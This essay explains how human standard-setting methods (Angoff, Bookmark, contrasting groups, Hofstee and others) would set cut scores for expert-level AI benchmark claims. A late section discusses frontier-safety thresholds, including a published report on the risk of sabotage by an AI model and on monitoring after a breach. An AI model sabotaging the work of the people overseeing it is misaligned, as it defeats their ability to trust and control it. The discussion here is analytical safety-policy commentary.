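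On a 40-question test with equally difficult questions, a candidate with a 50% chance of answering each one correctly has an expected score of 20, and a candidate 0.7 logits higher has one of about 27.

In principle, judges could cancel out this effect by moving their bookmarks. Suppose a judge wants the boundary at an ability of 1.0. With a 50% rule, the last question before the bookmark should have a difficulty of 1.0. With a 67% rule, the judge should stop earlier, at a difficulty of 0.29, because that rule adds 0.71 to give a cut score of 1.0. A judge who ignores the rule and stops at the same page both times will get a cut score of 1.0 with the 50% rule and 1.71 with the 67% rule.

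*The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned subject experts to use a response probability of either 67% or 80%. The two groups produced substantially different cut scores, though the scores would have been similar if the experts had compensated properly for the difference in probability.

A mathematical argument supports 67%. Huynh showed in 1998 that a correct answer is most informative about a person's ability when the chance of giving one is (*c* + 2)/3, where *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. Without guessing, this is two thirds. On a four-option question with *c* = 0.25, it is 75%, which is the success rate of someone who has a two-thirds chance of knowing the answer and guesses otherwise. In 1995, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US school test, adopted similar figures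 of 74% for multiple-choice questions and 65% for written answers.

But this argument is based only on the information from correct answers. Kolstad notes in *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention* that including the information from wrong answers would favour a figure closer to 50%. South Carolina used 50% for its reading test. The choice depends on how confident users of the result need to be, and a licensing board has more reason to require a high probability than the people running a school survey.

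Kolstad's example is the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey in the United States. Its designers placed each reading task at the point on a 500-point scale where an adult had an 80% chance of success, though they did not use a Bookmark panel. The 80% rule put the top of the lowest literacy level at 225, whereas a 50% rule would have put it at 183. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), that change alone would have cut the share of adults in the lowest level from just over 20% to 9%.

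Benchmark scores for AI depend on a similar choice, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) tested models repeatedly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and scored them under several standards. The strictest suits work in which no error is acceptable, a looser one suits work in which people would also make some mistakes, and a third suits users who ask several times and take the majority answer. A common measure in computer science, "pass@100", is at the other extreme and gives credit if any of 100 attempts is correct. Psychometricians have to infer a person's probability of answering correctly from a statistical model, because the person would remember the question after the first few attempts, but developers can estimate an AI system's probability by running it 100 times and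 counting the correct answers.

### Three methods on one examination

The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of judges. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had six professors apply several methods to the same 250 questions. The professors defined the borderline candidate as someone who had worked only one day since getting the licence. The researchers then applied the cut scores to the 2,622 people who had taken the examination.

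| Method | Cut score | Candidates failing |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 71.3% | 37.0% |
| Bookmark | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| Ebel | 62.2% | 20.3% |

The choice between Angoff and Ebel changes the result for 438 people. Park and colleagues point out that the judges used the Angoff method without seeing how real candidates had done on each question, which may explain why its cut score was so much higher. They also note that the Ebel cut score was close to the examination's existing pass mark of 60%. This is only weak evidence that the Ebel score was right, because the people who write the questions already have 60% in mind.

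### An Angoff panel for a science benchmark

Imagine a benchmark of 300 four-option questions at graduate level, with 100 each in biology, chemistry and physics. Each science needs its own panel, because a borderline expert in chemistry may know little physics. The chemistry panel consists of 13 chemists who have supervised people at about the level in question. They sit the test, read the description of a borderline expert and discuss it. For each question, the organisers then ask:

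*Imagine 100 chemists who only just fit this description. Each works alone for up to 30 minutes without reference material. How many would choose the correct answer?*

The difficulty of a test question depends partly on the conditions under which people answer it. The physicians in Microsoft's medical study did much better when they could look things up, so a panel that didn't specify the conditions would be setting a cut score without knowing how hard the test was.

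With four options, even a chemist who has no idea has a 25% chance of being right. If *K* of the 100 chemists know the answer and the rest guess blindly, the expected number of correct answers is:

K + (100 − K)/4 = 25 + 0.75K

A question that 40 of the borderline chemists know should therefore get a rating of 55, and a judge who rates it 40 has not accounted for guessing. Zieky and Perie say that ratings should ordinarily be no lower than the guessing rate. The exception would be a question with a wrong answer so tempting that fewer than 25 of the borderline chemists get it right.

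Suppose the developers can choose between two versions of the chemistry test. One has a mix of routine, demanding and very hard questions. For the other, they kept mainly questions that experts often miss, because these make it easier to tell strong models apart.

| Type of question | Borderline experts who know the answer | Angoff rating | Number in mixed version | Number in hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
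| Routine | 80% | 85 | 40 | 0 |
| Demanding | 40% | 55 | 40 | 20 |
| Very hard | 8% | 31 | 20 | 80 |
| **Cut score** | | | **62.2%** | **35.8%** |

Borderline experts would do worse on the hard version, so its cut score is lower. A score of 50% would fail on the mixed version and pass comfortably on the hard one. Someone who assumed that experts must score 80% or 90% on an "expert-level" benchmark would wrongly count 50% on the hard version as a fail.

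The hard version's low cut score is only about 11 percentage points above blind guessing, so a system that guessed all 100 answers would still pass about 1% of the time. On a 25-question test with the same mix of questions, the pass mark would be 9, and the guesser would pass about 15% of the time. The hard version also contains no routine questions, so passing it would not show that a model can do the everyday chemistry that borderline experts usually get right.

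Errors by the judges would also have a larger effect on the hard version. If they overestimated the borderline expert by 10 points on every very hard question (the direction of error Bejar found), the cut score would rise by 2 points on the mixed version and by 8 on the hard one. Showing the judges how real chemists had done would help if the developers had tested enough chemists on each question.

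The other methods would have different problems. Nedelsky's would allow only four possible ratings per question. Bookmark would need answers from many chemists to order the questions by difficulty, and answers from AI models would be no substitute, since a question that is hard for a model may be easy for a chemist. Ebel's would have the advantage of letting judges mark a question as "questionable", to record that an expert has no particular need to know the answer. Judges could do this for the hummingbird question from Humanity's Last Exam, which an Angoff panel would give a low rating and leave in the test.

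None of the prominent AI results discussed so far used a panel like this, though a less prominent benchmark may have used one. Researchers can also give models an exam that already has a cut score, or pass mark. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) did this with certification exams from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy. The IAPP's pass mark is 300 on a scale that goes up to 500, which the study equates to roughly 66% to 83% of questions answered correctly. A model that got 75% right could therefore have passed or failed, and finding out would require the conversion table for the exact questions it answered.

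## Cut scores from the scores of people at known levels

A judge on an Angoff panel has to predict how an imaginary borderline candidate would answer each question. Judges who know real test takers have the easier job of saying what level those people have reached, and the organisers then look at their scores. Zieky and Perie recommend this approach wherever the judgments are trustworthy, because teachers and supervisors regularly assess other people's competence, while hardly anyone estimates probabilities for a hypothetical group.

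The judge must have seen enough of the person's work and must judge only the skill that the test measures, so a supervisor shouldn't mark a pharmacist down for arriving late. The judgment should describe the person's skill at around the time of the test. Judges shouldn't know the test scores, because they may treat the first few they see as the standard for everybody else. Teachers may also have a reason to be lenient if they suspect that somebody will use the results to evaluate their teaching.

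### The borderline group

In the borderline-group method, judges name people who are neither clearly competent nor clearly incompetent, and the cut score is the median of those people's scores. Suppose supervisors name nine borderline pharmacists, who score 12, 30, 31, 31, 32, 33, 33, 34 and 35 on the 40-question dosage test. The median is 32. The mean is 30.1, lowered by the person who scored 12 and probably didn't belong in the group. Mistakes like this affect the median less than the mean.

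Borderline people are usually a small share of the test takers, so judges may struggle to find enough of them. Cizek relays measurement researcher Richard Jaeger's warning that judges tend to put people they don't know well into the borderline group. If the group's scores vary widely, the judges may have done this, or they may disagree about what "borderline" means.

Sometimes a later event can identify the borderline group. *Standard Setting for Courses*, a University of Calgary medical school policy, takes the students who passed a course in 2015 but later failed Part 1 of Canada's national qualifying examination, and uses their median course score as the borderline score. No teacher had to decide who was borderline. However, these students were below the national examination's standard, so their median may be slightly too low.

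For an expert-level claim in chemistry, heads of laboratories could name chemists who have just begun to plan syntheses without supervision, and the benchmark's developers would test them. Recruiting 30 such chemists would be harder than recruiting 13 judges, but nobody would have to guess how the chemists would score.

### Contrasting groups

The contrasting-groups method uses people whose scores span the range where the cut score might be. Judges classify each person as competent or not yet competent, and the organisers calculate the percentage of people at each score who were judged competent. They usually set the cut score where this percentage reaches 50%, so that a test taker with that score is as likely to be competent as not.

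With few people at each score, the percentages rise and fall erratically from one score to the next. Suppose that on a 100-point test the judges consider 40% of the people who scored 48 competent, 60% at 49, 45% at 50, 70% at 51 and 65% at 52. Taken literally, these percentages mean that someone with 49 should pass and someone with 50 should fail. Averaging each percentage with its two neighbours gives 48% at 49, 58% at 50 and 60% at 51, which puts the cut score at 50. Zieky and Perie advise organisers to choose the smoothing method before collecting the data, so that nobody can accuse them of picking the one that gave the result they wanted.

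Zieky and Perie consider this the method with the strongest theoretical basis, and the only one that lets organisers estimate how often they will wrongly pass or fail someone. It needs a lot of data. They suggest aiming for at least 100 people at each level, which can mean classifying far more than 200 if most test takers are competent. The classifications can also be wrong. Cizek says organisers should examine the quality of the classifications as carefully as they examine the test.

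In 1976, Ronald Berk described an early version that grouped people by whether they had received effective teaching in the subject, instead of by judges' opinions. AI developers do something similar when they test specialists and outsiders, as GPQA's developers did. Such groups are easy to form from people's qualifications, but someone with a doctorate in chemistry may not fit the description of an expert chemist.

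### Sorting whole pieces of work

Some tests produce essays, reports or designs, which judges can assess directly. In the body-of-work method, which dates from the early 1990s, they read everything a test taker produced and assign the whole set to a level, without knowing its score. Zieky and Perie describe three rounds:

1. For training, the judges sort five to eight sets of work and discuss their decisions.
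2. They sort about 30 sets from across the score range, to find roughly where each boundary lies.
3. They sort another 20 to 30 sets from around each boundary, to locate it more exactly.

In one example, all the judges rated work that scored under 46 as basic and work that scored from 61 to 71 as proficient. They disagreed about work that scored from 46 to 60, so the cut score had to be in that range. The organisers then find the score that best separates the two levels, as they would in the contrasting-groups method.

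The body-of-work method would suit benchmarks made of office work, such as GDPval. In GDPval's comparisons, a model's work can beat a professional's even when neither is usable. A body-of-work panel would read each piece by itself and decide whether, say, a competent accountant could send it to a client. The panel would also need a separate marking scheme, because the method can turn its judgments into a cut score only if each piece already has a score.

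### Asking how many people may fail

A panel can follow any of these methods correctly and still set a cut score that 70% of a graduating class would fail to reach. In the 1980s, Beuk and Hofstee proposed compromise methods, in which judges also state the pass rate they expect or the failure rate they would tolerate.

Beuk asks each judge for the minimum percentage of correct answers that a passing candidate should need and the percentage of candidates who should pass. Suppose the judges' averages are 70% correct and an 80% pass rate. When the results arrive, only 60% of candidates have reached 70% correct, so the judges can't have both. Beuk's method gives up more on whichever number the judges disagreed about more. If the standard deviation of their answers was 5 points for the cut score and 10 for the pass rate, each point off the cut score goes with two points off the pass rate. Suppose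 also that lowering the cut score by one point lets another 2% of candidates pass. The two sides then meet when the cut score has fallen by *d* points:

80 − 2*d* = 60 + 2*d*

This gives *d* = 5, a cut score of 65% and a pass rate of 70%. If the judges had agreed more closely about the cut score, with a standard deviation of 2, the compromise would have lowered it less, to about 67%.

The Hofstee method uses four limits: the lowest and highest acceptable cut scores, and the lowest and highest tolerable failure rates. On a graph of failure rate against cut score, the organisers draw a straight line from the lowest cut score and highest failure rate to the highest cut score and lowest failure rate. They also draw a curve showing the share of candidates who would fail at each cut score. The cut score is set where the line meets the curve.

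*Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* reports a trial of the Hofstee method on the 320-question Korean Medical Licensing Examination. On average, the panelists would accept a cut score between 61.4% and 70.4% and a failure rate between 3.43% and 11.3%. These answers produced a cut score of 65.0%, which 7.92% of candidates would fail to reach. The panelists answered again after two rounds of an Angoff exercise with yes/no ratings, and the cut score fell to 63.8%, with 6.68% failing. The Angoff cut score started at 67.8% and settled at 61.9% after five rounds, only six questions below the second Hofstee result.

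Hofstee's limits can also be used to check another method. In Park and colleagues' study of Korean radiological technologists, the judges' limits allowed a cut score between 52.8% and 70%. The same judges' Angoff cut score was 71.3%, above the highest cut score they had said they would accept.

Sometimes the line and the curve don't meet, for example because more candidates fail at the lowest acceptable cut score than the judges will tolerate. The method then produces no cut score, and the authority has to decide whether to accept more failures or a lower cut score. Even when the method works, the candidates' results influence the standard, so it is open to the same objection as showing performance data to an Angoff panel.

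### An expert average is not a cut score

Suppose experts average 65 on a benchmark, non-experts average 35, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the groups are equally large, the curves cross at 50, halfway between the averages. Someone who scores 50 is as likely to be an expert as not, so the contrasting-groups cut score is 50.

At any other score, the two bell curves give the number of experts for each non-expert:

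experts per non-expert = (size of expert group / size of non-expert group) × e^(0.3 × (score − 50))

The 0.3 is the gap between the averages divided by the square of the standard deviation, or 30/100. If the groups are the same size, there are about 4.5 experts for each non-expert at a score of 55, so a person with that score has an 82% chance of being an expert.

The answer changes if experts are rare. If only one test taker in ten is an expert, there are nine non-experts for each expert before anyone looks at the scores. The cut score is now the point where the exponential factor equals 9 and cancels that majority:

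50 + ln(9)/0.3 ≈ 57.3

| Score | Chance of being an expert, equal groups | Chance of being an expert, one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 55 | 82% | 33% |
| 60 | 95% | 69% |
| 65 | 99% | 91% |

With equal numbers of experts and non-experts, a score of 55 is well above the cut score, although it is ten points below the expert average. If only one person in ten is an expert, 55 is a failing score, because two thirds of the people who get it are non-experts. The expert average is the wrong place for the cut in both cases.

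Applying the possible cut scores to 1,000 people, of whom 100 are experts, shows what using the average would do:

| Cut score | Experts who fail | Non-experts who pass | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| 57.3 | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| 65 (expert average) | 50 | 1 | 51 |

A cut at the experts' average score keeps out nearly all the non-experts but also fails half the experts. A panel using Hofstee's method would probably object to that. If its members would let at most 10% of practising experts fail, they couldn't set the cut above about 52.

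*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, a forum post that puts groups of people and AI models on one scale, estimates the capability of domain experts at 2.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same estimate, and the post concludes that frontier models crossed the expert threshold in 2025. But if 2.54 represents a typical expert, many experts fall below it, and a model could have reached expert level earlier. Finding that date would require an estimate for the least capable people who still count as experts.

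The cut score also depends on who the non-experts are, even if the experts' scores stay the same. If the non-experts were members of the public who averaged 15, the equal-groups cut score would fall to 40. If they were advanced doctoral students who averaged 55, it would rise to 60, and 31% of each group would be on the wrong side of it. A claim that a model scores above the cut is therefore much weaker if the developers recruited the non-experts from the general public.

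It isn't clear what share of experts to assume for an AI system. A pharmacist who takes a licensing test comes from a pool of candidates, and past results show roughly how many are competent, but a new model has no such pool. Developers could assume equal groups and say so, which amounts to asking whether the score is more typical of an expert or of a non-expert. They could also count how many earlier systems with similar scores turned out to be competent at the work, provided someone has checked.

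### The cost of errors

A 50% rule treats wrongly passing someone and wrongly failing someone as equally bad. To allow for different costs, let C_fp be the cost of wrongly passing a person (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of wrongly failing one (a false negative). If people with a given score have a probability *p* of being competent, passing them has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp, and failing them has an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Passing them is better when:

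*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If wrongly passing someone is twice as bad as wrongly failing one, a person should pass only if the probability that they are competent exceeds 67%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. If wrongly passing someone does no harm, the threshold is zero, so everybody should pass and there is no reason to have a cut score.

On the invented benchmark, the costs move the cut score like this:

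| Costs | Probability needed | Cut score, equal groups | Cut score, one expert in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passing is four times as bad | 0.8 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Equally bad | 0.5 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| Wrongly failing is four times as bad | 0.2 | 45.4 | 52.7 |

The same formula shows what using the expert average as a cut score implicitly assumes. If the two groups are the same size, a cut at the expert average of 65 is right only if wrongly passing a person is about 90 times as bad as wrongly failing one. If one person in ten is an expert, the ratio is 10. Ratios like these may be reasonable for airline pilots, but a developer who picks the average because it was the only human figure available hasn't considered how bad each error would be.

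People rarely have exact costs to put into the formula. Zieky and Perie suggest asking the decision-makers to imagine 100 people, of whom 50 are qualified, and to choose between passing all of them and failing all of them. Someone who would fail them all next considers a group with 70 qualified people, then perhaps one with 60, until the choice is too close to make. If that happens at 65, the cut score should be the score at which 65% of test takers are qualified.

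### Deploying a system and warning about one

A hospital deciding whether to let an AI system read scans alone has good reason to set a high cut score, because wrongly passing the system would give patients bad diagnoses, while wrongly failing it would leave radiologists working as before. If the hospital treats a wrong pass as four times as bad as a wrong fail, then with equal groups the cut score on the invented benchmark would be about 55.

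A developer watching for a dangerous capability has the opposite problem, because "passing" means treating the model as if it has the capability. A wrong pass leads to unnecessary precautions, whereas a wrong fail leaves a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If a wrong fail is four times as bad as a wrong pass, the cut score is about 45. A model that scored 50 could then, without contradiction, be too weak to deploy as an expert and strong enough to set off the warning.

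Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April version of the company's policy on severe risks, has a warning line of this kind. The policy sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, one of which is defined by human performance. A model reaches it if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" includes the best one, so the level is far above that of a borderline researcher. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds". When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. If the model is far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold.

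Testing errors are one reason to set the alert lower. Another is that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, and Google's alert thresholds are supposed to catch such models too. On the invented benchmark, if models typically gained five points between assessments, a warning at 45 would have to drop to 40. Google's framework describes the alert and critical levels in words and gives no score for either.

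The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also names human levels. For chemical and biological weapons, the comparison is with a small number of world-leading specialists. For AI research, one way to meet the threshold is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Another is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In psychometric terms, it has written performance standards but has not set cut scores.

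A company can act on a warning without a cut score. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier AI research threshold, which concerned the work of an entry-level researcher. But the company was finding this increasingly difficult to rule out and considered the assessments too subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. The cost rule recommends reporting before a threshold is confirmed when a report takes little effort and an undetected danger could do serious harm.

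METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats whether a model has crossed a warning threshold as a separate question from how dangerous it is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if models cross it before the risk is high.

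On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. A company preparing for a danger has good reason to act before it arrives, whereas a licensing board can't certify pharmacists on the basis of next year's expected graduates.

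OpenAI's handling of Astra's cybersecurity skills followed a similar order. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treated preliminary evidence that the model might meet the Critical threshold as a reason for stronger safeguards. The firm conclusion came two weeks later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. False alarms lead to unnecessary safeguards, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A developer who set the warning line at zero would incur that overhead for every model, including those with no hacking ability. Constantin also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold, so the threshold may change.

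### What benchmark papers would have to publish

None of these methods works with a group average alone. The borderline-group method requires each borderline person's score, and the contrasting-groups method requires the number of experts and non-experts at each score. The human baselines in Microsoft's medical study, 22% and 36%, are averages. An average of 36% could come from a group in which every physician scored close to 36%, or from one in which just over a quarter scored 80% and the rest scored 20%. A system that scored 50% would beat every physician in the first group but just under three quarters of those in the second.

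Even two averages aren't enough to find the cut score. On the invented benchmark, suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, while the non-experts' stays at 10. The averages are still 65 and 35, but the equal-groups cut score rises from 50 to about 54. If the two standard deviations are swapped, it falls to about 46. Publishing the standard deviations would help, but publishing the individual scores would be better, because readers wouldn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve, which real scores often don't.

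Testing more people also makes the cut score more precise. With ten experts and ten non-experts, chance differences in who took part would give the cut score of 50 a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. With 100 in each group, the margin would be about 1.4 points.

Each person also has to answer enough questions to have a meaningful score. A developer who wants human answers to 300 questions might split them among 30 people, with ten questions each. This can give a good estimate of the group's average, but individual scores would vary widely by chance. If a person would get 65% right in the long run, their score on ten questions has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so scores of 50% and 80% would be common. On 100 questions, the standard deviation would be about 5 points. If nobody can answer that many, the developer could give everyone some of the same questions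 and use item response theory to put people who answered different sets on one scale.

An anonymous table with one row per person would be the most useful thing to publish. Each row would give the person's level and the evidence for it (a supervisor's judgment, for example, or only a degree), the questions they attempted, their answers, and the time and reference material they had. The evidence for the level is the hardest part to recover later, though it is also the easiest to leave out. If the table listed everyone with a doctorate as an "expert", readers could compute a cut score for having a doctorate, but not for being able to do the work. For that, the developers would have to ask somebody who had watched these people do it.

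## Disagreement among judges

A panel's cut score is an average of its judges' individual scores, which may differ widely. The 13 Angoff judges in Cizek's table ended with a cut score of 73.8%, but their individual scores ranged from 63% for the most lenient judge to 79% for the strictest. They differed in severity, meaning how much they expected of a borderline candidate. Judges can also be wrong about which questions are hard, regardless of their severity. Even if all the judges on a panel agree, another panel or method might produce a different cut score for the same test.

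### Strict and lenient judges

To measure differences in severity, psychometricians take the standard deviation of the judges' individual cut scores, *s*. Dividing it by the square root of the number of judges, *n*, gives the standard error of the panel's cut score:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

The standard error estimates how far the cut score would typically move if the organisers recruited another 13 judges from the same pool. The standard deviation was 6.90 points in the first round of ratings and 4.65 in the second, so the standard error fell from about 1.9 points to about 1.3. For a panel of this size, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either side of the average, which gives a range of 71.0% to 76.7% after the second round. Halving the standard error would take four times as many judges, or 52.

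Judges can disagree even when the standard error is small. The next table shows how many of the 13 judges would pass a candidate at various scores if each applied their own cut score.

| Candidate's score | Judges who would pass the candidate, round 1 | Judges who would pass the candidate, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 |
| 74% | 6 | 6 |
| 75% | 6 | 7 |
| 77% | 11 | 10 |
| 79% | 12 | 13 |
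| 82% | 13 | 13 |

A candidate with 74% passes, although seven of the 13 judges had final cut scores above that. Six would fail a candidate with 75%. With 130 judges who differed this much, the panel's cut score would have a standard error of only 0.4 points, but nearly half of the judges would still fail the candidate with 75%.

The formula also assumes that the judges are a random sample and rate independently. Cizek cites Richard Jaeger's point about this assumption and adds that real panels often violate it. Organisers tend to invite people they know or who volunteer. By the second round the judges have heard one another's reasons, so their ratings are no longer independent, and the true error may be larger than 1.3 points.

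### Why agreement after discussion proves little

Between the rounds, the spread of the judges' cut scores shrank by about a third. The six lenient judges, who started below the average, all raised their cut scores, by 3.8 points on average, while the seven who started above it lowered theirs by an average of only one point. The lenient judges may have learned that the questions were easier than they had thought, or they may have given way to more confident colleagues. Cizek warns that one dominant participant can produce this kind of convergence, and the ratings alone can't rule that out.

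Discussion can also push a panel further in the direction it already leaned, an effect known as group polarization. Suppose most of the judges privately expect a borderline expert to score about 80%. After hearing reasons for being strict, they might settle on 85%, with less spread than before. The standard error would fall even though the cut score had moved away from the judges' independent estimates.

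According to Fitzpatrick's review, as Cizek summarises it, discussion polarises people more than learning what others think does. Hearing that the group's average is extreme also polarises them more than seeing the full range of opinions. An organiser who wants to limit polarisation should therefore show the judges all 13 ratings instead of the average. Having judges write down their ratings privately, structuring the discussion and making the task less subjective also help.

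The standard error doesn't reflect a shift that affects every judge equally, because the differences between the judges stay the same. If the discussion typically moves a panel's cut score by three points in either direction, the real uncertainty is √(1.3² + 3²), or about 3.3 points, rather than the 1.3 that the formula gives.

### A second panel or another method

Organisers can look for such shifts by running a second panel that never meets the first. The cut score is then the average of the two results, and half the difference between them is a rough estimate of its standard error. If the panels arrive at 71% and 77%, the cut score is 74%, with a standard error of about three points. If each panel had a standard error of 1.3 points and nothing else differed, their results would typically be about 1.8 points apart. A gap of six points therefore suggests that the panels pictured different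 borderline candidates, or that a very persuasive member swayed one of them. A small gap is weaker evidence that no shift occurred, since two panels can agree by luck.

Different methods can produce different cut scores even with the same judges. In the Korean study of radiological technologists, the cut score was 62.2% with Ebel's method and 71.3% with Angoff's. More judges would have made each figure more precise without closing the gap.

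*Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* (Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that methods usually give different pass marks, although one study found no difference between Angoff and contrasting groups. It quotes the measurement researcher Robert Brennan, who sees little reason to expect different methods to agree. This is a fair defence of the methods, since estimating probabilities and classifying real people are different tasks. But it doesn't help an authority choose between pass marks of 62% and 71%, and any choice the authority makes after seeing how many candidates would fail under each is open to suspicion.

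### When a judge misjudges the questions

Tavakol and colleagues also measured how well individual judges' ratings fit together. At the University of Nottingham, 358 final-year medical students took two tests of 90 questions each. Eight members of the clinical faculty had rated the questions by the Angoff method, without seeing any student results. For each judge, the analysis has four steps:

1. Add up the judge's ratings to get that judge's cut score.
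2. Use item response theory to find the ability of a student who would be expected to get exactly that score.
3. Calculate the chance that a student of this ability would answer each question correctly.
4. Compare these chances with the judge's ratings.

This check always compares the judge's estimates with how a student at the judge's own cut score would do, so a very demanding judge can do perfectly on it, and it can't show whether the cut score is too high. The judge's overestimates and underestimates have to cancel out across the test.

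The average gap between a rating and the calculated chance was 0.14 on both tests, or 14 percentage points. The researchers converted this into a consistency index:

consistency = 1 − (average gap / largest possible average gap)

A judge whose ratings matched the calculated chances exactly would score 1. The eight judges averaged 0.78 on one test and 0.79 on the other, and no judge scored below 0.74. Tavakol and colleagues call this fairly consistent. The panel's average ratings also correlated closely with the calculated chances, at 0.83 and 0.84.

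Some individual ratings were far off, however. On one question, two judges put the borderline student's chance of answering correctly at 0.80 and 0.75, when according to the students' results it should have been 0.31 and 0.36. Comparing the two judges with each other would not have revealed the error, because their ratings differed by only 0.05. Under the discussion procedure that Zieky and Perie recommend, judges don't discuss ratings this close.

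Such errors can largely cancel out on a test with a mix of questions. Suppose a judge makes the kind of error that Bejar found, and the ratings move only half as far from 60% as they should:

rating = 60 + 0.5 × (true percentage − 60)

On the mixed version of the invented chemistry test, this judge would set the cut score at 61.1% instead of the correct 62.2%, which hardly matters. On the hard version, the judge would set it at 47.9% instead of 35.8%, so a model that scored 45% would fail when it should pass.

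### Language models as Angoff judges

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, 2026) tested whether language models could do the judges' work. Ten faculty members and five models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, each rated the same 120 four-option questions from a second-year medical examination taken by 73 students in the United Arab Emirates. The models received the faculty's training material, the correct answers and the students' earlier grades. Neither group discussed its ratings.

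| | Ten faculty members | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cut score | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| Most lenient and strictest judge | 59.2% and 81.2% | 66.2% and 72.2% |
| Standard error of the cut score | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Correlation with the questions' real difficulty | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Students who would fail | 21 | 21 |

The study separates the variation in ratings into parts. Some of it comes from differences in severity, and some from judges disagreeing about particular questions. The error in the cut score depends on both:

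error² = (severity variance / judges) + (judge-by-question variance / (judges × questions))

For the faculty, this is 52.6/10 + 209.5/1,200, or 5.26 + 0.17 = 5.43, and the square root is 2.3. Disagreement about particular questions made up 65% of the variation in their ratings, but it almost disappears when the ratings are averaged over 120 questions. Severity made up only 16% of the variation but accounts for about 97% of the squared error. Adding judges would therefore improve the cut score's precision much more than adding questions would.

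As Kassab points out, the models may agree because they have similar training data and designs. Their smaller error therefore doesn't necessarily mean they are more accurate. If all five overestimate borderline students by four points, 500 models of the same kind would probably do so too, with a very small standard error. The students' grades may also have pulled both groups towards the same answer. Each model rated the questions only once, so nobody knows how much its cut score would change on a second attempt.

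The correlations with real difficulty are better evidence, and they slightly favour the models. But the study didn't test whether the difference between 0.44 and 0.55 could be due to chance, and the difficulty figures come from the whole class, not from borderline students. The models also defined borderline students differently. DeepSeek used grades near the pass mark, while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, relied mainly on the difficulty of the questions. I would not go beyond Kassab's recommendation to use models as assistants to a human panel.

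 For an expert-level claim there is a further difficulty, since language models would be helping to set the pass mark for language models.

Kassab also applied the Cohen method, which places the cut score 60% of the way from the guessing rate to the score of a student at the 95th percentile. 26 students failed under it, five more than under Angoff. The two methods' cut scores probably agreed to within a point, although the paper reports 68.2% for Cohen and 64.7% for the faculty's Angoff ratings. It describes subtracting about 4.5 points from every cut score to allow for measurement error in the students' scores. But on a four-option test the Cohen formula can't give more than 25 + 0.6 × 75, or 70%, which the subtraction would reduce to 65.5%. The 68.2% therefore looks like the figure before subtraction, and the matching Angoff figure is 69.1%.

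### Experts marking the work of AI systems

Severity also affects benchmarks that rely on graders instead of an answer key. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of second-language teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson or giving a learner feedback. They recruited 221 practitioners from 45 countries, mostly language teachers and people who produce teaching and assessment materials, along with academics and some learners. Practitioners agreed on 89.8% of verdicts about whether an answer met a particular criterion.

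The 89.8% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because graders who pass nearly everything will agree often even if they pay no attention. If two graders each passed 91% of answers at random, they would agree about 84% of the time (0.91² + 0.09²). A rate of 89.8% would then cover only a little over a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which makes this kind of correction, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.362 for these verdicts.

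The practitioners also rated the tasks and criteria on a five-point scale, and stable differences in how severely they rated accounted for 27% to 33% of the variation. Edgell and colleagues argue that such disagreement reflects real differences in teaching philosophy and shouldn't be dismissed as noise. That may be true, but a model's score would still depend on which practitioners marked its work. The practitioners also judged that the benchmark's own reference answers failed about 19% of the criteria. If all criteria counted equally, those answers would have scored about 81%, below a cut score of 85%.

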